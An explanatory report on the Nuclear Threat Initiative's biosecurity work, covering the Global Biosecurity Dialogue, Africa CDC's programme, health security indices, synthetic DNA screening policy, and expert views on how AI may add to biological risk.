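# NTI's Global Biosecurity Dialogue and its work on AI and biology

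## What is the Global Biosecurity Dialogue, and what has NTI achieved with governments?

The Global Biosecurity Dialogue is a series of international meetings at which government officials, scientists and funders agree on steps to prevent accidental and deliberate harm from biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit based in Washington, launched the series in 2018. Its biosecurity team, NTI | bio, also scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, runs crisis exercises for senior officials and follows diplomacy on the treaty banning biological weapons. NTI has no authority over governments. In an interview that NTI (2026) published, Jake Jordan, who leads the team, said that it is neither a laboratory nor a regulator but works between the two.

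NTI's *Biosecurity Dialogues* defines biosecurity as policies and practices that protect against the deliberate misuse of biology. Biosafety concerns accidents, such as the infection of a laboratory worker or the escape of a pathogen. The two overlap, since a laboratory that cannot account for its samples is at risk of both theft and accidents. The Dialogue has dealt with both biosecurity and biosafety. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause harm. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no formal verification system, so no inspectors check whether its members comply.

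Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, set up NTI in 2001, mainly to reduce nuclear dangers. It soon began working on biology too, helping to create a network through which Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials shared information on outbreaks, and later an organisation, CORDS, that linked such regional networks. In 2004 it paid for a US National Academies study that named seven kinds of experiment deserving careful review before they began. According to NTI (2026), this list informed later US policy on dual-use research.

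Beth Cameron led NTI | bio when the Dialogue began. Jaime Yassif later led it and was still doing so in January 2025. Jordan, who had worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020, returned in March 2026. Global Affairs Canada, through its Weapons Threat Reduction Program, and Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for most of the Dialogue's meetings. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, also supports NTI's biological work.

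### A forum for voluntary commitments

Governments could already have their biosafety and biosecurity assessed through a Joint External Evaluation. In this voluntary process, which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, experts score a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to public health threats. By August 2018, 62 countries had completed one. Only 3% of them had sustainable capability in biosafety and biosecurity, and 70% had little or none, according to the slides for NTI's *Global Biosecurity Dialogue* (2018). A year later, NTI (2019) reported that fewer than 11% of 77 assessed countries had shown the capabilities that WHO requires. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the group of countries had grown and NTI had worded the standard differently, but in both, most of the assessed countries fell short.

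NTI believed that biosecurity got too little money and attention within global health, that nobody was using common, measurable goals, and that countries were not acting together. The Dialogue was meant to address these problems. Participants would develop a shared understanding of the threat, identify the obstacles in their own country or region, volunteer for new actions and report on them at later meetings, which NTI proposed to hold once or twice a year. NTI also wanted to involve donors while a country was still drafting its national plan, to shorten the time between a bad assessment and a funded response. Commitments were voluntary, so any pressure to keep them came from having made them in front of peers and funders who would be there again the next year.

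NTI divided the work into three streams. The policy frameworks stream looked for measurable steps towards biosecurity laws and tried to interest parliamentarians and funding agencies in them. In the capability development stream, participants would set up regional resource centres, train specialists and get more biosecurity experts onto the teams that carry out WHO's evaluations. The emerging risks stream was to hold tabletop exercises, develop common indicators and work with young biotechnology companies on the governance of dual-use research.

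The first Dialogue took place in London in June 2018. More than 60 people attended, from foreign ministries, public health, defence, agriculture and law enforcement. According to NTI, they agreed on the Dialogue's format, which covered its workstreams, use of regional experts and tracking of progress. NTI meant the Dialogue to contribute to two larger bodies: the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries that help each other prepare for epidemics, and the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a G7-led coalition. At a follow-up event that NTI describes in *Taking Action to Advance Biosecurity and Biosafety Globally*, officials from Finland, the Netherlands, Mali, the World Bank and WHO discussed how countries could pay for improvements that an assessment had shown they needed.

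The African Union and its health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), hosted the Dialogue's second meeting in Addis Ababa from 7 to 9 May 2019. More than 80 senior officials and experts attended, with 43 countries represented, and drew up four new proposals. COVID-19 then moved the Dialogue online, where more than 170 people from nearly 40 countries met in February 2021 and pledged 12 specific actions (NTI, *First Virtual Global Biosecurity Dialogue Yields Important Pledges to Strengthen Biosecurity*, 2021). The list NTI drew up at the closing session includes a pool of regional experts to help countries carry out commitments made through regional bodies, and an "Exemplary Laboratory" project that would supply safety and storage equipment suited to a laboratory's existing infrastructure (NTI, 2021).

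About 100 people met online that September to review progress. NTI reported "considerable progress" and mentioned large regional programmes in Africa and the Caribbean, but it did not report on each of the 12 pledges. The next full meeting was postponed from autumn 2021 to December and then to 10–12 January 2022. NTI (2022) counted more than 90 participants, who committed to seven further steps. Around 50 people met in Cape Town in November 2022 for the first in-person meeting since 2019, and NTI (2022) reported a long discussion there of the risks from new technology. A slightly larger group met online between 28 February and 7 March 2023 to advance the five areas of work chosen in Cape Town, and NTI (2023) promised a full meeting late in the year. NTI hosted the 2023 Dialogue in Bangkok with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health and a regional network of public health laboratories. NTI's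 project page still describes the Dialogue in the present tense, but its list of activities omits the Bangkok meeting and includes no Dialogue meeting after the online sessions of early 2023.

It is hard to establish what became of the pledges, because NTI's announcements of the later meetings list new commitments without an itemised account of the old ones. The commitments also became vaguer. Anyone can check whether an exemplary laboratory exists, but "foster the next generation of biosecurity leaders", one of the five areas from Cape Town, could describe almost any activity. In 2018 NTI complained that the field lacked common measures of progress. In January 2022 participants undertook to develop outcome measures and financing indicators, and that November, more than four years into the Dialogue, they were still calling for biosecurity systems with clear performance indicators. Without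 such measures, nobody could judge the Dialogue's own progress. The promises may have been kept, since a ministry can change a rule or buy a safety cabinet without telling NTI. But tracking was supposed to distinguish the Dialogue from other conferences, and it is the part of the Dialogue's work with the least public evidence.

### The Africa CDC initiative

The best evidence that the Dialogue changed anything comes from Africa. Amira Elfadil Mohammed Elfadil, then the African Union's commissioner for social affairs, launched an Africa CDC initiative on biosafety and biosecurity at the opening of the Addis Ababa meeting. The African Union's press release, *Social Affairs Commissioner Launches Africa CDC Initiative to Protect Africa* (2019), dates the first discussions of the initiative to after the London Dialogue. NTI helped get it started by convening more than 50 experts in Johannesburg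 in June 2019 for what it called the initiative's first technical workshop. During the pandemic, NTI also sponsored online training for nearly 100 people from 14 countries in eastern Africa, by its own count, and for smaller groups in western and northern Africa.

Africa CDC turned the initiative into a strategy for 2021 to 2025. Its *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* drew on answers from 297 people in 53 of the African Union's 55 member states. Many of them worked in the institutions that the strategy was meant to help, but the evaluation is fairly frank. All five planned regional working groups existed and had met 100 times in total. African heads of state had adopted a model legal framework, and the training programme had certified 315 professionals at its first level. But Africa CDC had filled only 40% of the posts it planned for this work,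 only four institutions that handle dangerous pathogens had obtained certification, and many countries had not found roles for the newly trained people in their health services. The evaluators thought that dependence on donors threatened all of this work.

Sources differ on how far countries have adopted the legal framework, a model law that has no effect until a parliament passes it. The evaluators reported that seven countries had drawn up roadmaps, and that work to write the framework into national law was at an early stage in places such as Zimbabwe and Botswana. Masuku (2025), presenting the programme's milestones for Africa CDC, listed this step as done in seven countries. Kebede and James, in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, put the number of states that had adopted the framework at 12. These sources may be counting different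 things. The evaluators' account is probably the safest to rely on because it is the most specific and the least flattering.

The African Union's own account supports the claim that the London meeting started the conversation. That account may not be fully independent of NTI, because John Nkengasong, who directed Africa CDC at the time, also sat on NTI | bio's advisory group, as NTI noted when reporting a speech in which he backed the initiative. Kebede and James write that most of the implementation came through SIMBA, a project of the Global Partnership that Canada largely pays for. They co-chair parts of SIMBA and have their own reasons to stress its role, but the evaluators also list NTI as one supporter among several, alongside the Canadian government, two US agencies and the World Bank. The Dialogue seems to have provided an occasion and a public commitment at the right moment, while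 Africa CDC and its donors did most of the rest. Nobody can say whether they would have done that work a year or two later without the Dialogue.

By 2026 the programme had trained and certified more than 650 people, according to *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* (Ngailo, 2026). A new strategy for 2026 to 2030 follows the programme's first and emphasises national ownership and financing. At the launch, Talkmore Maruta of the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, which works with Africa CDC on the programme, said the real measure of success was not the number of people trained but whether countries could use the capacities they had gained to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

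### Scoring countries on their preparedness

NTI also puts pressure on governments by grading them. With the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Economist Impact, a research company, it developed the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the political and environmental risks they face. The average score was 40.2 out of 100 in the first edition, in 2019, and 38.9 in 2021. NESA (2021), a US defence studies centre, repeated the 2019 average in a briefing, along with the warning that few countries had shown their capacities would work in a crisis. Yassif has presented the index as a low-cost way to create political accountability, because a minister can see exactly where the country lost points.

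COVID-19 soon raised doubts about what the scores meant. The United States ranked first in 2019 and went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. In *PLOS ONE* in 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD coped with the first months of the pandemic. Its developers replied that they measure the tools a country has, and that no index can predict whether its leaders will use them. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including NTI staff, reported in *BMJ Global Health* that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality once they corrected for unreported deaths and the age of each population. The correction is reasonable, since COVID-19 killed mainly old people and many poor countries failed to count most of their deaths. Still, the developers were partly defending their own index, and an association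 across many countries does not show that any one country's ranking is accurate, so the index is more useful for checking what a country has in place than for predicting how it will fare.

NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026), published in July, puts the average score of 54 countries at 41.5, up from 32.4 in 2021, with gains in all but two of them. The largest rise, of 20 points, was in detecting and reporting outbreaks. Scores for biosecurity (14.9) and biosafety (18.2), the Dialogue's own subject, also improved but remained very low, and the score for oversight of dual-use research was 1.9. Only eight countries track the locations of their facilities with dangerous pathogens. So African states have been building laboratories and surveillance faster than they have been learning to secure them, seven years after the launch in Addis Ababa. Wilmot James, who co-wrote the account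 of SIMBA and advises the Brown University centre that developed the Africa index, said that "capacity without safety and security training is a liability, not an asset," according to allAfrica's *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved but Its Funding Has Not* (2026).

Funding is the other concern. Seven African countries newly showed public evidence that they had committed to finance health security, but 18 that had done so before no longer did. NTI staff have called for a global tracker of pandemic spending. Participants in the Dialogue made a similar request in January 2022, when they asked for indicators of whether biosecurity was adequately funded.

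### Exercises at Munich and outbreaks of unknown origin

Foreign and defence ministries seldom think about epidemics, unlike health ministries, which are used to planning for them. To reach foreign and defence officials, NTI held an event on biological threats in 2019 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and military officials. NTI's *Bridging Health and Security Sectors to Address High-Consequence Biological Risks* describes the event. It included a tabletop exercise, in which senior people talk through a fictional crisis as the organisers reveal it in stages. NTI ran further exercises with the conference in 2020 and 2021.

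The March 2021 exercise had the most consequences, some of them unwelcome. In its scenario, an unusual strain of monkeypox virus appeared in a fictional country and spread around the world over 18 months. Late in the game, the players learned that terrorists had released a virus engineered in a poorly supervised laboratory. Until then, they had to decide what to do without knowing whether the outbreak was natural, and they found that no international body was clearly responsible for finding out. WHO has experience tracing natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation when a government alleges that somebody has used a biological weapon. Neither arrangement clearly covers other outbreaks, such as a suspected laboratory accident.

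NTI proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a standing team under the UN Secretary-General that would combine public health and security expertise and start work quickly when the source of a serious outbreak was unclear. The argument for it is that evidence decays and positions harden, so an existing team has a better chance of finding the source than one governments must first negotiate. The long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 makes the need for such a team plausible, but it also shows the main difficulty. A state that does not want to share its samples or laboratory records can refuse a UN team as readily as it can refuse WHO, and the proposal relies on political pressure to discourage refusal.

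In May 2022 mpox, the disease that the monkeypox virus causes, began to spread in Europe and North America. The fictional outbreak had also started in May 2022, and people on social media wrongly took this as proof that NTI had planned the real one or had known of it in advance. Sequencing linked the virus to strains that had circulated in Nigeria years earlier, and it killed a very small share of the people it infected, unlike the engineered strain in the scenario. Planners use real pathogens and near dates because participants then take the exercises more seriously, so a coincidence like this can happen again.

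### Talks with China and the weapons convention

A UN mechanism would need the support of the large powers, and relations between the United States and China have left few official channels for discussing biology. NTI keeps an unofficial channel open through a Track II dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. The two sides met in 2024 and again, online, in January 2025. According to NTI (2025), the second meeting covered oversight of dual-use research, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and safeguards for AI in the life sciences. The stated outcome was modest. Participants "expressed interest in working together", and the organisers hoped to meet in Beijing later that year. Such talks rarely produce more in public, and their value depends on what participants then tell officials at home.

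The dialogue also covers training future biosecurity experts, and NTI does some of this itself through its Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition for students and early-career professionals. In October 2026, NTI named a cohort of young experts, chosen from more than 200 applicants, to meet members of The Elders, a group of former world leaders (NTI, 2026).

NTI is one of many outside organisations that supply ideas and expertise to BWC delegations, some of which have very few staff. Much of its work there is on transparency. The convention has no inspections, so members learn about each other's activities largely from the declarations that governments choose to submit. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), NTI officials David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix argue that outside groups can build practical tools for this reporting and point out its shortcomings.

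AI has revived hopes of checking whether states comply with the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance, and Jordan sees the convention's next review conference, in 2027, as a chance to explore what AI could contribute. Software could plausibly compare a state's declarations with its scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies. But it could not determine what a discrepancy means, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment. Somebody would still have to visit or demand an explanation, and the convention has no inspectors.

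A working group of governments is now negotiating over verification and six other subjects, and is due to send recommendations to the review conference. Stiefel and Essix reported progress at its August 2026 session, particularly on a new mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology. Delegations still disagreed strongly about transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to withhold them. When the session closed, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report.

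## How does NTI try to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA and research?

In October 2018, four months after the first Dialogue, NTI launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative. The Dialogue had brought governments together, but NTI thought biotechnology was advancing faster than they could oversee it, so the new initiative was for people who fund biological research, supply its materials or publish its results. Its premise was that no single group could manage the risk, but each could stop a dangerous project at a different point. A funder can decline to pay for an experiment, a DNA company can refuse an order, and a journal can hold back a paper. NTI had already supported one such check through the 2004 National Academies study, which identified seven "experiments of concern".

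The Wellcome Trust, the World Economic Forum and WHO took part in the launch, where NTI and its partners agreed to pursue five ideas: a universal platform for screening DNA orders, biosecurity standards for funders and grantees, financial incentives for biotechnology investors, insurance incentives, and seals of approval for experts and institutions that followed good practice. NTI's 2026 account of the results lists a screening tool, an agreement among funders, and commitments by scientific publishers to check risky findings before releasing them, but does not mention insurance, investors or seals of approval. Those three ideas seem to have made less progress, perhaps because they relied on businesses expecting to profit from preventing harm that would mostly fall on other people.

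### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company that makes DNA. This technique, DNA synthesis, is routine in vaccine and drug research, but it could also let someone obtain parts of a pathogen without handling a natural sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how a company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. Companies began to screen orders in the late 2000s, and some of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to a common screening protocol.

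An order reaches the company as a string of letters, along with the customer's name, institution and address. Software compares the string, and usually the protein it would encode, with databases of known genes. If the closest match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags a possible "sequence of concern". The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA, and it checks more closely if the order was flagged. A trained employee then reviews the flagged orders. Many are harmless, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, and others come from vaccine researchers who have good reason to order them. The employee may ask the customer about the project before releasing the order, refusing it or reporting it to the authorities.

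The review takes time from someone who understands both the biology and the rules. A company that skips it can sell DNA faster and more cheaply, so careful companies pay for safety that their competitors undermine. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a free-rider problem.

NTI and a group of technical experts developed the Common Mechanism, which is free, open-source screening software that a company can run on its own computers without showing its customers' designs to anyone else. The initiative started from *Universal Platform to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* (2018), a paper by Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the tool was meant to lower barriers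 such as the cost of building a screening system and the difficulty of fitting one into existing commercial practice. It also gives companies a shared baseline, whereas each had previously drawn up its own list of hazards. The software only compares sequences, so a company still has to check its customers and employ somebody to judge flagged orders. The same paper concluded that many companies would need further incentives, particularly outside the United States.

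NTI handed the tool to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body it had set up for such work, which launched in Geneva in 2024. Screening software needs a permanent organisation to maintain it because its databases go out of date. It also needs users in countries that might hesitate to adopt a tool from a security organisation in Washington. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works for IBBIS, write that the Swiss location was chosen to avoid appearing aligned with a single national system.

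It is harder to establish who uses the Common Mechanism, because anyone can download it without IBBIS being able to count them, and companies can choose among several alternatives. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, lists two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, and a range of commercial ones. Zakaria and colleagues report that in IBBIS's own map of the industry, only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide had a publicly identifiable way of screening orders. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries said the companies they used did little or no screening.

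The figure of 69 probably understates coverage, because some companies may screen without advertising it and the consortium's members account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so market share is also a poor measure of safety. And companies that promise to screen may do it badly. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 providers shipped material of concern to a fictitious organisation, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Sentinel Bio, one of NTI's funders, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Public evidence suggests that providers are far from meeting either goal.

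### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, where nobody outside has to see the sequence, so a system that screens orders to companies does not cover it. In May 2023 NTI published *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report on what these machines could do and how to govern them. It argued that manufacturers should vet their buyers and build sequence screening into the machines, and that governments should require this before the technology improved and spread. Vetting buyers is easier than screening sequences, because a manufacturer deals with each buyer once, but the machine may run for years and make thousands of sequences.

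US policy has since moved towards controlling the use of DNA synthesis machines as well as their sale. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, White House rules issued in November 2026 require any machine that a federally funded laboratory buys to refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. The rules don't cover machines already in use, a problem that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised in comments to *Science*, as reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

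### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening software looks for sequences similar to known threats, so it may miss a harmful protein whose sequence is unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. The Microsoft-led team included DNA companies, developers of screening software and IBBIS. They used AI protein design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins and parts of viruses. Software predicted that many variants would keep roughly the original shape, which largely determines a protein's function, despite their altered sequences. The team then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools.

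The tools were good at recognising the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, and some tools did much worse than others. Developers then updated their software. NTI reports that the updated tools detected 72% of the variants on average and 97% of those most likely to still work. IBBIS controls access to the sensitive data, and researchers must apply to see it.

The 97% figure is more important, because a variant that has lost its function poses no added danger if screening misses it. But the team made none of these proteins. It used predicted structures to estimate which variants would work, and a protein with the right predicted shape may still not function in a test tube. The experiment therefore shows that certain sequences got past certain programs and that an update caught most of them. It cannot show how many of the missed sequences were harmful, let alone that anyone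 could turn one into a weapon. It also left out the customer check and the human reviewer, so it tested only part of the screening process and did not measure the chance that a company would have shipped the DNA.

In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, part of NTI's series on AI and biology, Teran (2026) reports analysts' concern that comparing sequences may not be enough once AI tools can design working biological agents that match nothing on a watchlist. Critics of US policy have raised this broader objection too, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built around lists may quickly become obsolete. Patching the screening software does not fully solve this problem, because developers can only update it against designs they have thought to generate. Zakaria and colleagues note that the updated tools still performed unevenly in later stress tests.

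One response is to screen for function, by predicting what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) research and prototype models for this purpose. These models would need to be accurate on unfamiliar sequences, but Teran reports that biological models still struggle most with cases unlike their training data. The same weakness also makes it harder for attackers to design a new biological agent that works.

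Other proposals would have design tools add evidence that screeners can check. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, and NTI has a prototype for signed design records that accompany a sequence. These measures work only if the designer used a tool that supports them, so a missing watermark would mean little while many tools do not add one.

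The strongest reply seems to be Zakaria and colleagues' view that screening is one of several imperfect layers, alongside customer checks, export controls, oversight within institutions and disease surveillance. A customer whose unfamiliar sequence gets past the software may still fail an identity check. Known pathogens also remain dangerous, and similarity is a good way of finding them. The objection is a good reason not to rely on sequence comparison alone, but not a reason to abandon it. It also makes customer checks more important, which is a problem because free software helps least with that part of screening.

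### Funders, journals and WHO

DNA screening does not address the risks of research that a well-known laboratory carries out openly and with good intentions. To reduce those risks, NTI turned to funders, who can ask about them before an experiment begins. In June 2024, it launched the Bio Funders Compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development. Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund were the other founding signatories.

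CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) sets out five promises. Signatories will review the biosafety and biosecurity of projects before funding them, and afterwards assess whether the researchers followed good practice. Each will write a plan for doing so, name a person or team responsible, and share what it learns with other funders. The announcement describes no outside check on whether they comply. Because each signatory writes its own plan, two funders could both keep these promises while applying very different standards.

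The founding list also limited what the Compact could change at first. CEPI has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates or technologies, so its reviews can affect real research. But NTI and Sentinel Bio exist partly to promote biosecurity and needed little persuading, and the list included none of the large government agencies that pay for most academic biology. NTI held a second forum for non-governmental funders in May 2025 and described the group as growing. A better sign of success would be a major research agency turning down or redesigning a project because of a review it would not have done before.

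NTI has also supported international guidance on dual-use research from WHO. In 2022 WHO published a framework that advises governments, research institutions, funders and publishers on recognising and managing such work. The framework has much in common with NTI's initiative, including the view that many groups share responsibility. WHO attended the initiative's launch four years earlier, which suggests some contact between the two organisations. But WHO drew on many experts and governments, and the resemblance does not show that NTI's advocacy changed the text. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether countries write it into their own rules.

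Reviewing research before it starts is now federal policy in the United States. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy rested on the principles that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole research system must assess risk, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting it. NTI's claim that the 2004 study informed such policies is reasonable, though many other people have since helped develop the idea.

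### US rules on DNA screening

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its first screening guidance in 2010, but no company had to follow it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI put pressure on companies without a new law, by directing agencies that fund life sciences to require their grantees to buy DNA only from companies that screen. The White House turned this into a detailed framework in April 2024. The first stage, due in April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The second was to lower the threshold to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

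President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order called for stronger enforcement and aimed to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated quarter of US work on human pathogens. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also treated screening as a safeguard, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) noted. The two administrations disagreed about AI regulation but adopted much the same policy on synthetic DNA. The replacement framework did not appear until 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

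Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government previously relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now also test suppliers by trying to get hazardous orders past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

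No enforceable rule carries out the order's wider aim. Companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. The policy only calls for agencies to encourage screening of all orders, and NTI points out that there is no mechanism to back this up. 王 reported that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but made the same criticism, and hoped that it would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Testing is the main difference between the new policy and the old framework, so a shortage of funds would badly weaken the policy.

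Only Congress can set rules for the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen orders and customers, undergo audits and random tests, and share information about suspicious orders while protecting customers' privacy. Courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on companies. To reduce the burden, the bill would allow faster reviews for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

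The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, with rules that also cover sales to foreign customers and tests that include AI-designed sequences.

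American rules could also influence companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign companies have a strong reason to meet American standards. Other governments have been slow to set their own standards. Britain's guidance is voluntary, New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification, and the European Union is still considering a proposal with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. China has no national screening guidance, though some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

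### How much of this did NTI cause?

NTI called for many of these measures before governments adopted them. NTI and the World Economic Forum published a report proposing standardised screening, and a 2023 NTI report called for controls like those in the new US policy on benchtop machines. But the federal government's biosecurity advisers had recommended attention to DNA orders in 2006, and both the industry protocol and the first HHS guidance predate NTI's initiative. HHS had begun to rewrite that guidance in 2022, before the benchtop report. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the recent momentum to the pandemic, fear of AI-enabled weapons, concern about foreign weapons programmes, and an industry unusually willing to accept regulation.

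Other groups and experts also supported screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised S.3741 when the senators announced it. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduced an open letter that researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed in June 2026. People and ideas move between these groups, so even the officials who wrote the policy might struggle to say where a particular idea came from. Ginkgo, where a co-author of NTI's 2018 paper worked, later endorsed screening bills. Beth Cameron, the former head of NTI | bio, contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report with a section on screening.

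NTI's most plausible influence on the law is through the Common Mechanism, the screening tool it helped build. A government can more easily require screening when small companies can get the software free, and AEI credits low-cost tools, including the Common Mechanism, with helping screening spread. But two other free tools exist, so a mandate might have been practical without NTI's.

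## How much does AI add to biological risk, and where does NTI stand?

NTI's work on synthetic DNA led it towards AI, because software could change who orders dangerous sequences and what those sequences encode. NTI is concerned about two kinds of system. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT or Claude, answer questions in ordinary language, so they may help people with little scientific training, which could increase the number of people able to cause harm. Biological AI tools learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and make predictions or designs, mostly for specialists. They could increase the harm that a skilled person could do. The distinction is becoming less sharp, since an LLM can increasingly run a biological tool for a user.

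NTI's position dates from October 2023, when it published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023). The report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts in AI, biology and security, and did not seek consensus among them. Nearly all the experts thought someone could use an LLM to look up how to cause harm with a toxin or pathogen, but they disagreed about how much this would help. Sceptics said a search engine finds the same information, beginners cannot recognise an LLM's mistakes, and text is a poor substitute for laboratory practice. Others thought an LLM could explain why an experiment had failed, point the user to companies that do laboratory work for hire, or help a trained biologist move into a neighbouring field.

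They were also divided over biological AI tools. Some expected them to produce designs for agents more harmful than any in nature. Others doubted this, because predicting how a change affects one protein is much easier than predicting how it affects a cell, a patient or the spread of a disease. Even for proteins, specialists considered a tool successful if 20% to 50% of its designs met their criteria, and somebody still had to make and test the designs.

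The six recommendations were Carter and colleagues' own. They called for an international forum to develop safeguards and for governments to become able to change their rules faster. They asked AI developers to test their models, limit harmful outputs and control access, and to study less proven measures, such as restricting training data or computing power. They also recommended stronger DNA screening and AI tools to help countries prepare for pandemics. Some of the report has dated quickly. For example, they described the reasoning of LLMs as rudimentary, which is no longer true.

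### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI set up the forum itself. It reported that more than 25 people attended the first meeting, held online on 10 and 11 April 2024, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to be involved too. One said that AI's benefits would require investment but its risks would arise without any.

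The AIxBio Global Forum has more than 25 members, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, which names only those who wanted to be listed. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience, the research organisation RAND, and universities in China, Nigeria and Singapore. Several others work for NTI's existing partners, such as IBBIS, CEPI and Sentinel Bio, so the Forum, though international, is not very independent of NTI. It has no authority over governments or companies, but it can publish analyses, statements and recommendations, which members can take back to their own countries and organisations.

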